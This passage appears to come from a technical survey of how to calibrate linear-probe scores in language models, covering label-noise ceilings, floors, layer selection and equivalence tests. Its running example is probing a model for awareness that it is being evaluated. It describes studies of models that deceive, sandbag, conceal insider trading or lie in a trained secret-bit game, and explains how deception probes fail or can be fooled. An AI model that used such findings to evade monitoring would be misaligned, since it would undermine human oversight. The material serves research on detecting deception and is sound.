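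*Calibrated concept profiles* follows the same principle when it compares a model at different stages of training, by using the same resampled prompts for every stage. It also tests its intervals by generating two sets of prompts and checking whether the intervals cover the difference between the two sets as often as they should. If they don't, it widens the intervals by a stated factor.

### Why the data correction stays separate

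Dividing the score by the data ceiling as well would hide part of what the auditor wants to measure. The noise ceiling depends on the labels, while the data ceiling depends partly on how well the model represents the concept. If a model barely represents a concept, a probe might level off at 0.60. Rescaling so that 0.60 becomes 1.0 would give this probe a perfect score, which would mean only that more data wouldn't help.

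Dividing by both ceilings can also correct for label noise twice. In the spherical example, the limit with correct test labels is 0.91, so a learning curve of uncorrected scores would level off at about 0.81. Stretching the scale so that 0.81 becomes 1.0 raises the auditor's 0.74 to 0.89. If the auditor then corrects for wrong labels again, the score rises to 1.02, which is above the maximum of 1.0.

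A valid extrapolation adds the fitted gain from more data to the label-corrected score, but the result is much less certain than the label correction. If the corrected score lies between 0.77 and 0.87, the spherical formula gives a limit between 0.88 and 0.94. If the learning curve has leveled off, the limit is still 0.77 to 0.87. A combined interval of 0.77 to 0.94 would hide how much of its width comes from the choice of curve. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) has a sensible rule for a similar problem, which is to report the fitted limit only if the curve has flattened and otherwise to treat it as a lower bound.

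The auditor's results would look like this:

| Quantity | Estimate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC against the judge's labels | 0.74 (0.71 to 0.77) | 1,000 test transcripts |
| Noise ceiling | 0.875 (0.84 to 0.91) | 400 rechecked labels |
| AUROC against correct labels | 0.82 (0.77 to 0.87); 0.75 to 0.92 if a + b is between 0.15 and 0.35 | Both of the above, assuming that mistakes depend only on the true class |
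| AUROC against correct labels with unlimited training data | Roughly 0.82 to 0.93, before counting the error in 0.82 | Assumed learning curves, until the auditor measures one |

The intervals treat the transcripts as independent. With ten rewordings of each scenario, they would be wider.

### Which way the errors go

An auditor who underestimates the ceiling will make too large a correction and may falsely conclude that the model has the concept. Overestimating the ceiling makes the correction too small, so the auditor may miss a concept the model has. Most of the numbers below come from examples in earlier sections.

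| Mistake | Score | Estimated ceiling | True ceiling | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the reliability without taking its square root | Correlation | 0.64 | 0.80 | False "has" |
| Using the agreement between two annotators as the ceiling | Accuracy | 0.82 | 0.90 | False "has" |
| Treating four annotators' stable differences as noise, when the target is their own average | Correlation | 0.69 | 0.80 | False "has" |
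| Blaming the judge for the recheckers' random mistakes (3% of labels) | AUROC | 0.85 | 0.875 | False "has" |
| Estimating the ceiling with 5% positives and applying it to a balanced test set | AUROC | 0.61 | 0.85 | False "has" |
| Estimating the ceiling on a balanced set and applying it to a test set with 5% positives | AUROC | 0.85 | 0.61 | False "lacks" |
| Calling the same Qwen3 judge four times and treating its errors as independent | Correlation | 1.00 | 0.56 | False "lacks" |
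| Using raw vote shares from three annotators | AUROC | 0.95 | 0.875 | False "lacks" |
| Showing recheckers the judge's labels, so that they miss a third of its mistakes | AUROC | 0.92 | 0.875 | False "lacks" |

With judge models, the ceiling is probably more often too high than too low, because a judge repeats its own mistakes and different judges make many of the same ones. If the auditor has good reason to think that the ceiling can only be too low, the interval Maier and colleagues recommend, from the raw score to the corrected one, is better than a single number.

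Even with a correct ceiling, a "has" result can be false if the probe has learned the judge's mistakes, because those mistakes inflate the raw score. Similarly, *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* notes that independent, symmetric label swaps can only shrink its own measure, but errors that depend on the score could enlarge it.

### When to relabel instead

Scoring the probe only on the rechecked transcripts requires no assumption about the judge's mistakes, and it can be more precise than correcting the score for them. The table compares standard errors for the running example, assuming the recheckers are right and the transcripts are independent.

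| Rechecked transcripts | Corrected score | Score on the rechecked transcripts alone |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.035 | 0.042 |
| 230 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| 400 | 0.025 | 0.021 |

With fewer than about 230 rechecked transcripts, the correction is more precise than scoring on the trusted labels alone, because it also uses the other test transcripts. Above that number, scoring on the trusted labels is more precise and safer.

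Relabelling is also the better choice when the ceiling is very low. For the judge that mislabels 15% of each class when 5% of transcripts are tests, the correction multiplies the raw score's distance above chance by about 4.5, so an error of 0.03 in the raw score becomes 0.14 in the corrected one.

Neither relabelling nor correcting helps if nobody can label the transcripts with confidence, which is common with strategic deception. If people disagree because the transcripts are ambiguous, the auditor should spend the money on more votes per transcript instead.

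The rechecked transcripts must be a random sample, or a weighted one with known selection probabilities. Rechecking only those where the probe and the judge disagree inflates the probe's measured accuracy, because every corrected label changes to match the probe's prediction. Suppose a probe's predictions are random and 125 of the 1,000 labels are wrong. The probe will disagree with about half of the wrong labels, and fixing only those raises its measured accuracy from 50% to 56%.

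Targeted relabelling is better suited to training data. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) describes a way to flag suspicious training labels without any trusted labels, and 93% of the labels it counted as wrong were wrong.

Dropping the doubtful items and checking whether the conclusion changes may also be enough. The medical study did this with two judge models that disagreed about which wrong answers had survived rewriting. At the stricter threshold, one flagged 40% of them and the other flagged only one. The study's main result, the average drop in AUROC when the writing style changed, moved by at most 0.0023 with either judge. This check works better for a difference between conditions than for the score itself, because dropping doubtful items may leave an easier test set.

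### Has anyone tested the whole procedure?

The steps come from different fields: noise ceilings from neuroscience, the correction for unreliable measurements from psychology, the corrections for wrong labels from machine learning, and the standard errors for grouped data from the social sciences. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published test of the full procedure on safety probes, although someone may have tested it informally.

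The closest work is probably *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026), which places probe scores between a floor and a ceiling. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of simulated scientific studies, a task in which the best possible prediction can be calculated exactly. When the simulated data became noisier, a probe's R² for one quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe still covered about 80% of the distance from floor to ceiling. Without the ceiling, the drop in R² would have looked like a sign that the model's representation had got worse. Ceilings estimated from samples were close to the exact values.

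This is good evidence that rescaling a probe score can prevent a wrong conclusion. But Garg's ceiling measures how much information the model's input contains about the target, not how much wrong labels or too few training examples lower the score. Garg had no way to estimate even this ceiling for most of the re-examined published language-model probes, and so set it to 1.

*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) studies wrong labels and training-set size together, but in a fine-tuned classifier rather than a probe. It cautions that artificially added label noise is only a stand-in for real labelling mistakes.

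A proper test could use transcripts whose origins are known. Researchers would first train a reference probe on a very large, correctly labelled set. They would then give an auditor only a few thousand transcripts labelled by a judge model, plus a small audit, and repeat this with many samples. The 95% intervals for the label-corrected score should contain each probe's score on a large, correctly labelled test set about 95% of the time. The estimated data ceilings should be close to the reference probe's score. The labels would have to come from a real judge, because randomly flipped labels would automatically satisfy the correction's main assumption.

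## Testing a claim that a model has a concept

The auditor's probe has a corrected AUROC of 0.82. The classifier that uses only the words of the transcripts scored 0.72, or 0.79 after the same correction. A probe score close to its ceiling is weak evidence that the model has the concept if a classifier that clearly lacks the concept scores almost as well.

### The rescaled score

To take the floor into account, the auditor can calculate how much of the distance from floor to ceiling the probe covers:

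rescaled score = (observed − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A value of 0 means the probe is no better than the floor, and 1 means it has reached the ceiling. The table uses the auditor's uncorrected AUROC of 0.74 and noise ceiling of 0.875. The score for the untrained copy is also invented.

| Floor | AUROC of the floor | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| The same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the model | 0.62 | 0.47 |
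| A classifier that reads only the words | 0.72 | 0.13 |

In the last row, correcting the score, the floor and the ceiling for wrong labels again gives a rescaled score of 0.13. But if the auditor compares the corrected score of 0.82 with the uncorrected floor of 0.72, the rescaled score is 0.36, almost three times the correct value.

*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports 63.6% accuracy for a probe that identifies which of ten emotions a text describes. Chance accuracy is 10%, and a text classifier using TF-IDF, which weights each word by how often it appears in a text and how rare it is elsewhere, reached 54.6%. If the ceiling is 100%, the probe's rescaled score is 0.60 with chance as the floor and 0.20 with the text classifier as the floor. If ambiguous texts lowered the ceiling to 80%, these scores would rise to 0.77 and 0.35.

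A high floor also makes the rescaled score imprecise. The auditor's probe scores only 0.02 higher than the word classifier, and this gap has a standard error of about 0.016 if the two classifiers' sampling errors have a correlation of 0.5. The rescaled score could therefore be between about −0.1 and 0.3.

The probe can also add a lot of information to the word classifier even when the gap between their scores is small. If the two make unrelated mistakes and their scores are normally distributed, combining them would give an AUROC of about 0.89 against correct labels, compared with 0.82 and 0.79 separately. If the probe relies on the same words as the classifier, combining them would barely help. The auditor should therefore test the combination as well as compare the two. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) tested combinations of probes and language-model classifiers,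 and many performed better than either part alone.

### What each floor rules out

A probe score above chance shows only that the labels and activations are related in some way. Training on shuffled labels checks the procedure, because a score well above 0.5 would then suggest that information about the test labels has leaked into training.

A comparison with a text classifier is harder to interpret. The model computes its activations from the text, so if a label depends only on the text, the activations can't contain any information about it that the text lacks. A good enough text classifier would match any probe, even if the model represented the concept perfectly. A word classifier is a useful baseline because it is limited to vocabulary, so a probe that clearly beats it is probably using something more. If the label is about the model, such as whether it can answer a question correctly,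 it depends on the model's weights as well as the text, so a probe could beat even a perfect text classifier.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both a text classifier and always guessing the most common class. This is a sensible minimum, but the comparison is fair only if the text classifier has enough training data. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a TF-IDF classifier for toxic text had an AUROC of 0.84 with 500 labels and 0.90 with about 5,000. A probe may beat it at 500 labels only because the model's activations already group similar words together, so the probe needs fewer examples to learn the same vocabulary.

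Floors also differ a lot between concepts. Word patterns alone gave AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 for toxicity and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety training), which leaves little room for a probe to score higher. In the high-stakes study, though, the best word-statistics classifier did much worse than the main probe.

Researchers can lower the floor by choosing test items with misleading surface cues. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested probes that predict which capabilities a query requires on 220 such queries. The probes were 79% accurate on the property that each query was designed to disguise, while three text classifiers were about 62% accurate. This is better evidence that the model has the concept than a higher score on ordinary queries would be, although a stronger text classifier might close the gap.

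Comparing the model with an untrained copy tests whether training made the information readable. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trained probes to distinguish true from false statements in a dataset about animals. Four kinds of probe had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58 on a version of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights and 1.0 on the trained version. Training made the statements separable, but this doesn't prove that the probes detect truth. A trained model also encodes which words usually go together, which may be enough to identify many true statements.

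*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a probe on a randomly initialized BERT, an early language model, predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed a dead salmon photographs of people while scanning its brain, and a standard analysis found "responses". The paper recommends comparing a trained network's score with those of many randomized copies. For probing, this comparison removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller.

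### Control tasks with random labels

Earlier probing research focused on whether a probe might learn a task with little help from the representation. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studied probes that read a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, another early language model. A probe could do well by memorizing each word's usual part of speech.

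"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" measures how much a probe can memorize by assigning each word in the vocabulary a random tag and using that tag wherever the word appears. A probe can predict these tags only by recognizing the word and memorizing its tag. This is called a control task, and a probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

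A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A small neural network was 97.3% and 92.8% accurate, so its selectivity was 4.5 points. The network could memorize almost any assignment of tags to words, so its high accuracy was much weaker evidence about ELMo. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), possibly because individual words are easier to recognize in the first layer.

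*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to the design of control tasks. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag. The best strategy is therefore to memorize each word's tag, which makes the control task unlike the real one.

Assigning random labels to words doesn't suit a probe that gives one score to a whole transcript. Later studies use other controls, including shuffled labels, text classifiers and untrained networks. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) also trains the probe on activations compressed to 64 random combinations. That comparison shows how much information survives compression, but it isn't a floor, because the compressed activations still come from the trained model.

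The closest successors to control tasks randomize the labels while preserving one suspected shortcut. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, took activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning and inserted them, one at a time, into a run where the model had to answer immediately. They trained probes to predict which activations would produce the right answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUROC over 25 tasks was 0.84. But activations from early in the reasoning produced the right answer more often, so a probe could score above chance using only an activation's position in the reasoning.

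Two controls measured how well a probe can score from position alone. The first gave all activations at the same position one random label, and the average AUROC was 0.62. The second shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate, and the average was 0.55. With a ceiling of 1, the probes' rescaled score is 0.57 with the first control as the floor and 0.63 with the second, compared with 0.67 when the floor is chance. On average, the probes therefore picked up much more than position. For one task on a second model, Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe's AUROC of 0.52 was no better than that of one of its controls.

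The auditor can use the second method to test for multiple-choice questions. Suppose 60% of the transcripts labelled as tests contain one, compared with 20% of those labelled as ordinary use. The auditor shuffles the labels among the transcripts with multiple-choice questions, does the same among the rest, and trains a new probe. The new labels depend only on the format, so the best possible AUROC is

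0.5 + (0.6 − 0.2) / 2 = 0.70

The original probe's 0.74 is not much better than that.

### When the score has no room left to move

If nearly every probe scores perfectly, the scores can't be used to rank concepts, layers or models. *Calibrated concept profiles*, from November 2026, followed a small coding model, OpenCoder-1.5B, through training on about two trillion tokens. The paper's probes had to distinguish 164 Python constructs, such as a *for* loop, from the same words in other roles, such as inside a comment. The probes read the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to.

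Median accuracy rose from 0.65 to 0.998 by the first trained checkpoint, after only about four billion tokens, and was 0.999 at the end. At every trained checkpoint examined, at least 145 of the 164 constructs had an accuracy of 0.99 or more. AUROC was no more useful, with a median of 1.000. Even distinguishing *for* in a loop from *for* in a comprehension (a compact way of building a list) gave a median AUROC of 0.999 from the first checkpoint onwards.

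With the untrained model as the floor, the rescaled score at the first checkpoint is (0.998 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.99. This is strong evidence that training made the constructs linearly readable, but the score has almost no room left to show later changes. Two other measures did change. The median distance between held-out examples and the probe's decision boundary rose from 13.8 to 16.5 and then fell to 14.8. For 16 of the constructs, the study also switched off the neurons that responded most to each construct. This raised the model's prediction loss by a median of 0.06 more than switching off random neurons did at the first checkpoint, and by 0.40 more at the end of training.

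Neither a ceiling correction nor a floor can recover differences hidden by a saturated score, so the researcher has to use a harder test or a different measure. Hai and Li saw this with their bias probes. When every sentence contained a demographic word, AUROC was close to 1 at every layer of the two models they examined layer by layer. With the mixed sentences, the layers differed, and layer 1 or 2 was best in five of eight combinations of model and attribute. Their explanation is that the probes were reading individual words, which are easiest to detect in early layers.

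### How high is the floor for deception?

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple examples of honesty and deception, then tested them on more realistic responses from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. These included responses in which the model concealed insider trading or *sandbagged* (deliberately did badly on an evaluation). The AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of responses in unrelated chats, the main probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

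With chance as the floor and a ceiling of 1, the rescaled scores are at least 0.92. But *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), a summary by Apollo Research, the AI safety organization that ran the study, reports that GPT-4o did about as well as the best probes when it saw only the transcripts. This was despite the researchers spending more effort on improving the probes. With GPT-4o's score as the floor, the rescaled score is roughly zero. Llama may still represent deception, but these tests can't show that a probe detects anything a careful reader would miss.

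The probe responded far less to chats unrelated to deception, so Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suspect that it partly detects text *about* deception and not just deceptive text. It sometimes flagged honest confessions of earlier deception, and some of its other mistakes had no obvious explanation. The 1% false-alarm rate therefore looks optimistic, because honest responses in conversations about deception would probably trigger more false alarms than unrelated chats. The researchers call the performance "insufficient as a robust defence against deception", and Apollo Research wanted tests where the transcript doesn't make the deception obvious.

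*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (2026) tests probes on models trained to misbehave without putting the behavior into words. The AUROC for detecting bias was 0.58 on these models, compared with 0.74 when the textual evidence was present. For sandbagging, it was 0.51, compared with 0.89. The bias probe therefore lost two-thirds of its margin over chance (0.5), and the sandbagging probe lost nearly all of its margin.

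This suggests that the text-only floor was close to the full score for sandbagging and made up most of the score for bias. The special training may also have changed how the models represent these behaviors, so the text may not explain the whole drop. But in the study's other tests, just removing revealing text, such as system prompts and written reasoning, lowered AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38.

*The Illusion of Intent* reports a larger drop for probes that detect malicious requests. Their AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after the researchers removed highly predictive words. The paper concludes that the probes relied on keywords, which is probably right, but a probe with no information left would score about 0.5. A score below 0.10 means that the probe ranked the benign request above the malicious one in almost every pair, so the edited text still distinguished the classes very well. Removing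 the words may have created a new cue. The paper's other test avoids this problem by comparing benign and malicious prompts with the same vocabulary.

For the auditor's concept, the relevant floor is probably set by format. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* varied the format and purpose of prompts separately. Probes for evaluation awareness responded overwhelmingly to the structured format of benchmarks and failed to generalize to free-form prompts. A probe that separates benchmark questions from ordinary chats may therefore detect only layout. The auditor should test the probe on evaluations written as ordinary chats and on ordinary requests written as multiple-choice questions.

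### Testing on a different dataset

A probe trained and tested on the same dataset can use anything that distinguishes its positive and negative examples. Natarajan and colleagues trained probes for Gemma 2 9B on each of ten deception datasets, and on nine of them the AUROC was at least 0.993. A probe trained only on simple factual statements, with the honest and deceptive instructions that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used, averaged 0.689 on the same ten datasets. Its AUROC was 0.984 on a game in which the model has to be convincing, 0.518 on sandbagging and 0.374 on one part of the MASK honesty benchmark.

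The near-perfect scores show that the labels were easy to predict within each dataset, but they don't show that the probes found deception. The transfer scores are more relevant to that claim, because a quirk of one dataset is less likely to help on another. A low transfer score is still hard to interpret, because a probe could detect one kind of deception and miss the others, and some of MASK's labels are disputed. A score of 0.374 means that the probe tended to rank honest responses as more deceptive than deceptive ones. Reversing its scores would fix that, but nobody could know to do so without labels from the new dataset.

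The floor for a transfer test has to be measured on the same transfer test. When Mehrafarin and Konstas trained a probe on one task and tested it on another, the average AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.84 to 0.66. The position shortcut's AUROC also fell, from 0.55 to 0.52. With the shortcut's AUROC as the floor and 1 as the ceiling, the probe's rescaled score is 0.63 within tasks and 0.30 between them. About half of the probe's advantage over the shortcut therefore carried over to new tasks, which is decent evidence that the tasks share some structure.

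### Picking the best layer

Researchers often train a probe at every layer and report the best one. If they choose it by its test score, that score will be too high on average, because they are partly selecting for luck. The table shows the effect when no layer contains any signal, the layers' errors are independent, and each AUROC has a standard error of 0.03, as it would with a balanced test set of about 370 transcripts.

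| Layers tried | Average AUROC of the best layer | AUROC that the best layer exceeds 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 40 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

If the auditor tried 40 such layers and used the threshold for a single layer, there would be an 87% chance that at least one passed. Neighboring layers have similar activations, so 40 real layers are equivalent to fewer than 40 independent ones. But the effect can also be larger than in the table. In the medical study, the best layer scored 0.622 on shuffled labels.

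With 1,000 test transcripts, the best of 40 independent layers with no signal would score 0.54 on average. Choosing the best layer can't explain the auditor's 0.74, but it could easily explain the 0.02 gap between the probe and the word classifier, which has no layers to choose from.

Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, compared choosing a layer by its test score with choosing it on separate validation data. They tested models trained on electrical recordings from the scalp, in 36 combinations of model, dataset and training. Choosing on the test data raised the reported score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In nine combinations, it also changed whether the chosen layer appeared better or worse than the output layer. When layers were chosen on validation data, untrained copies matched or beat half of the models on sleep and emotion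 tasks.

Choosing among training prompts causes the same problem. Natarajan and colleagues gained 0.108 by matching probes to types of deception, but they chose the matches after seeing the results, so part of that gain must come from selection.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found little inflation in its probe scores. Its ordinary cross-validated AUROC was 0.005 higher than a stricter estimate for one model and 0.026 lower for another. The stricter procedure reselected the number of dimensions the probe used but not the layer, so these results provide little evidence about the effect of layer selection.

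The simplest solution is to choose the layer by cross-validation on the training data, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does. If there are too few examples for a separate test set, nested cross-validation repeats the choice inside each training split and scores the chosen layer on the examples left out. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) did this for 50 splits of 444 programming tasks. The layer chosen most often was chosen in only 16 splits, and its neighbors scored about the same, so little can be concluded from which layer came first.

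When a published result comes from the layer that scored best on the test set, a reader can apply a stricter significance threshold. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) divides the usual 5% level by the number of layers, and its weakest main result, an AUROC of 0.686 on 423 examples, passed easily. It also reports transfer scores from the best layer for each new domain, but treats them as optimistic upper bounds. This is reasonable because the paper argues that transfer is weak, and choosing the best layer could only make transfer look stronger.

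An auditor can also shuffle the labels and repeat the whole search many times, recording the best score each time. This gives a chance baseline that accounts for the similarity between layers. The auditor needs to run the same search on an untrained copy of the model, because that copy's score at one fixed layer is too low a baseline for a probe picked as the best of 40.

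## Testing a claim that a model lacks a concept

Suppose the auditor runs the same procedure on a second model and gets an AUROC of 0.52. With 1,000 test transcripts, this is not significantly above chance. This result doesn't establish that the model fails to recognize tests, because a test set that was too small or badly labelled could produce a non-significant result even if the model recognized tests quite well. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, recommends an equivalence test for claims that an effect is negligible.

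### Ruling out a score that would matter

Before looking at any scores, the auditor chooses the smallest corrected AUROC that would matter, say 0.60. Because reversing a probe's scores turns an AUROC of 0.40 into 0.60, the auditor tests both whether the corrected AUROC is below 0.60 and whether it is above 0.40. Running each test at the 5% level is equivalent to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between 0.40 and 0.60.

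The table shows three audits, each with a raw AUROC of 0.52. As before, a + b is the sum of the contamination rates.

| Test transcripts | a + b | Corrected AUROC | 90% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.49 to 0.57 | Rules out 0.60 |
| 200 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.44 to 0.62 | Inconclusive |
| 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.47 to 0.63 | Inconclusive |

None of the three scores differs significantly from chance, but only the first audit rules out 0.60. An auditor who skipped the label correction in the last row would get an interval of 0.49 to 0.55 and wrongly pass the model.

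The choice of 0.60 needs a practical reason. If the probe's scores are normally distributed, an AUROC of 0.60 means that the probe catches about 10% of tests when it flags 5% of ordinary conversations. The AUROC would also be 0.60 if the model recognized one test in five with certainty and did not recognize the rest at all, and a developer would probably want to know about that. A stricter limit of 0.55 would correspond to one test in ten, but it needs more data. If the true AUROC is 0.5 and a + b is 0.25, the auditor needs about 510 test transcripts for an 80% chance of ruling out 0.60, and about 2,030 for 0.55.

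Choosing the limit after seeing the result would defeat the purpose, because any result rules out effects of some size. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest effects its data exclude, but treats them as bounds, not as proof of equivalence. It calls the result inconclusive where the bound was as wide as ±0.427 standard deviations.

Ruling out an effect also requires enough independent items. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) concludes that an effect is smaller than 0.4 standard deviations, based on a test with 195 items that could detect an effect as small as 0.335. But the items came from only 75 prompts. If items from the same prompt were completely redundant, the smallest detectable effect would be about 0.54, which is too large to support the conclusion. The paper acknowledges that its bound holds when items are treated as independent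 but is less secure when only prompts are.

Even the first audit in the table rules out 0.60 only for the probe that was tested. In the spherical example with 4,096 dimensions, a probe that scores 0.57 after training on 4,000 of the judge's noisy labels could reach about 0.72 with unlimited training data. To make a claim about the model, the auditor also has to show that the whole procedure, including training, would have detected a concept of the chosen strength.

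### Positive controls

A positive control runs the same pipeline on a concept the model certainly has. If the pipeline misses that concept, a null result for another concept is very weak evidence that the model lacks it.

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, combined an equivalence test with a positive control to study whether models can report changes to their own activations. Ferrara altered a model's activations in some runs, left them alone in others, and asked the model whether anything had changed. Over 11,216 pairs of runs, the answers had an AUROC of 0.5007, and the equivalence test put the advantage over chance below 0.0015. For the positive control, Ferrara fine-tuned a model to report such changes. In the same pipeline, it correctly classified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered runs.

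This is unusually good evidence of absence, but it shows only that the information was missing from the models' yes-or-no answers. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, so its answers had an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Its stated confidence, however, distinguished altered runs from unaltered ones with an AUROC of 0.647. Linear probes on the activations detected the changes with accuracies of 95.8% and 75.0% in two models, so the information was present in the models.

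One successful control doesn't show how often a pipeline misses real effects. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) ran its test on about a hundred directions per layer whose removal was known to damage a small model's predictions. The test detected all of them at one layer but only 79% at another, where the rest would have looked absent. The paper couldn't test another 191 features because their concepts appeared too rarely in the test text, so counting them as absent would have been a mistake.

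A pipeline can also pass a positive control because it often reports a signal even when there is none. In one setting in *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information*, a method detected a planted signal in 16 of 20 attempts, but it also reported a signal in 11 of 20 attempts without one.

*Excess Separability* reports a failed positive control. It tested a model with 1.4 billion parameters whose training data contained 50 copies of a benchmark's questions. The model had demonstrably memorized them, but a linear probe could not distinguish them from comparable questions outside the training data. If the same probe found nothing in another model, that would not show that the other model hadn't memorized the benchmark.

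The control should be about as subtle as the target. For the target "this conversation is a test", the conversation's language would be a poor control because almost any probe can detect which language a text is in. A better control might be whether the conversation takes place in a classroom, if the text only implies this and the model gives the right answer when asked.

### No linear signal is not the same as no concept

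There is also a logical limit that no amount of data removes. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, describes an observer by which pairs of inputs it can tell apart. Let φ(s) be a model's activations for input s, and let p be a probe that reads them. Then

if p(φ(s₁)) ≠ p(φ(s₂)), then φ(s₁) ≠ φ(s₂)

because the same activations always get the same score. The reverse doesn't follow. Two inputs with equal scores may have identical activations, or activations that differ in a way the probe ignores. A probe can therefore show that the model does *not* distinguish two inputs only if the probe loses nothing of what it reads.

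A linear probe on 4,096 activations reduces them to one score, so moving the activations in any of the 4,095 independent directions perpendicular to the probe's weights leaves the score unchanged. For example, a probe with weights (1, 0) gives the activations (3, 1) and (3, 5) the same score of 3.

A low probe score can be misleading evidence that a model lacks a concept. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026), a probe for evaluation awareness in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 had AUROCs of 0.75, 0.44 and 0.72 at layers 13, 14 and 15. The model computes layer 15 entirely from layer 14, so the information can't disappear at layer 14 and then come back. Unless the 0.72 was luck, layer 14 contained the information in a form that the probe missed.

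Behavioral tests don't establish that a model lacks a concept. Mahran proves that a model that can draw every distinction a weaker model draws could, in principle, imitate the weaker model exactly, in which case no behavioral test could tell the two apart.

The theorem is about pairs of inputs, though, and having a concept takes more than telling two inputs apart. Two differently worded transcripts will almost always produce different activations, even in an untrained network. If any such difference counted as having a concept, nearly every model would have nearly every concept that depends on the text. A claim that a model lacks a concept is therefore useful only if it specifies a kind of readout. The auditor can defend a claim like "no linear probe at this layer and token position would score above 0.60 on transcripts like these", but a linear probe can't establish the much stronger claim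 that the model has no concept of being tested.

Trying a nonlinear probe is a reasonable next step, but a null result from that probe would have the same problems. The small neural networks in *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* consistently beat linear probes only on the larger of two datasets. The smaller dataset had 565 examples spread over 23 mathematical misconceptions, so the networks had little chance of finding anything that the linear probes missed.

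The same study shows that a null result may not carry over to other data. Linear probes on Gemma-2-2B for whether an answer option was correct had an F1 score of 0.575 on the smaller dataset and 0.477 on the larger one, where chance was 0.5. Perhaps the model couldn't solve the larger dataset's word problems. In that case its activations lacked the answers to those problems, but the model could still have had a representation of correctness.

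An auditor who uses a neural network as a probe should check that it can find nonlinear signals. One way is to plant a label that a linear probe can't detect, such as one that depends on whether the activations along two directions have the same sign.

### How a truth probe can score almost zero

Jayabahu shows that the choice of training examples can produce an AUROC near zero, so such a score does not by itself show that a model has hidden or lost the truth. In the secret-bit game, the system prompt states the bit and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the bit and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change at random from trial to trial.

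Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on ally trials, where the model should be honest.

| Trial | True bit | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally, bit is 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ally, bit is 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rival, bit is 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rival, bit is 1 | 1 | 0 |

The true bit and the expected answer are identical in every training example, so the labels can't determine which of the two the probe learns. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*. The two are opposite in the rival trials, so a probe that has learned the expected answer will rank those trials backwards, and its AUROCs for the truth and the expected answer will always add up to 1.

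Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B to play the game, and the model lied in every rival trial. At the final layer, the probe trained on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth, averaged over three training runs. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. The activations therefore still encoded the truth linearly, and the first probe was detecting something else.

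The second probe isn't the first one reversed, since a reversed probe would get the ally trials wrong. The second probe was trained on about twice as many examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels. But adding more ally trials alone would not have removed the ambiguity.

Aliasing doesn't always push the score below chance. Ally-trained probes had AUROCs of 0.815 on a Llama-3.1-8B model and 0.969 on a Mistral-7B model, though both models gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit.

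When testing a claim of absence, a score near 0.5 is more misleading than one near zero. If a probe predicts the expected answer perfectly and half of the test trials involve rivals, its AUROC for the truth is exactly 0.5. With enough trials, this score would pass the equivalence test even though another linear probe could predict the truth perfectly. The auditor should therefore report the score for each context separately and train the probe on examples where the possible meanings of the label give different answers.

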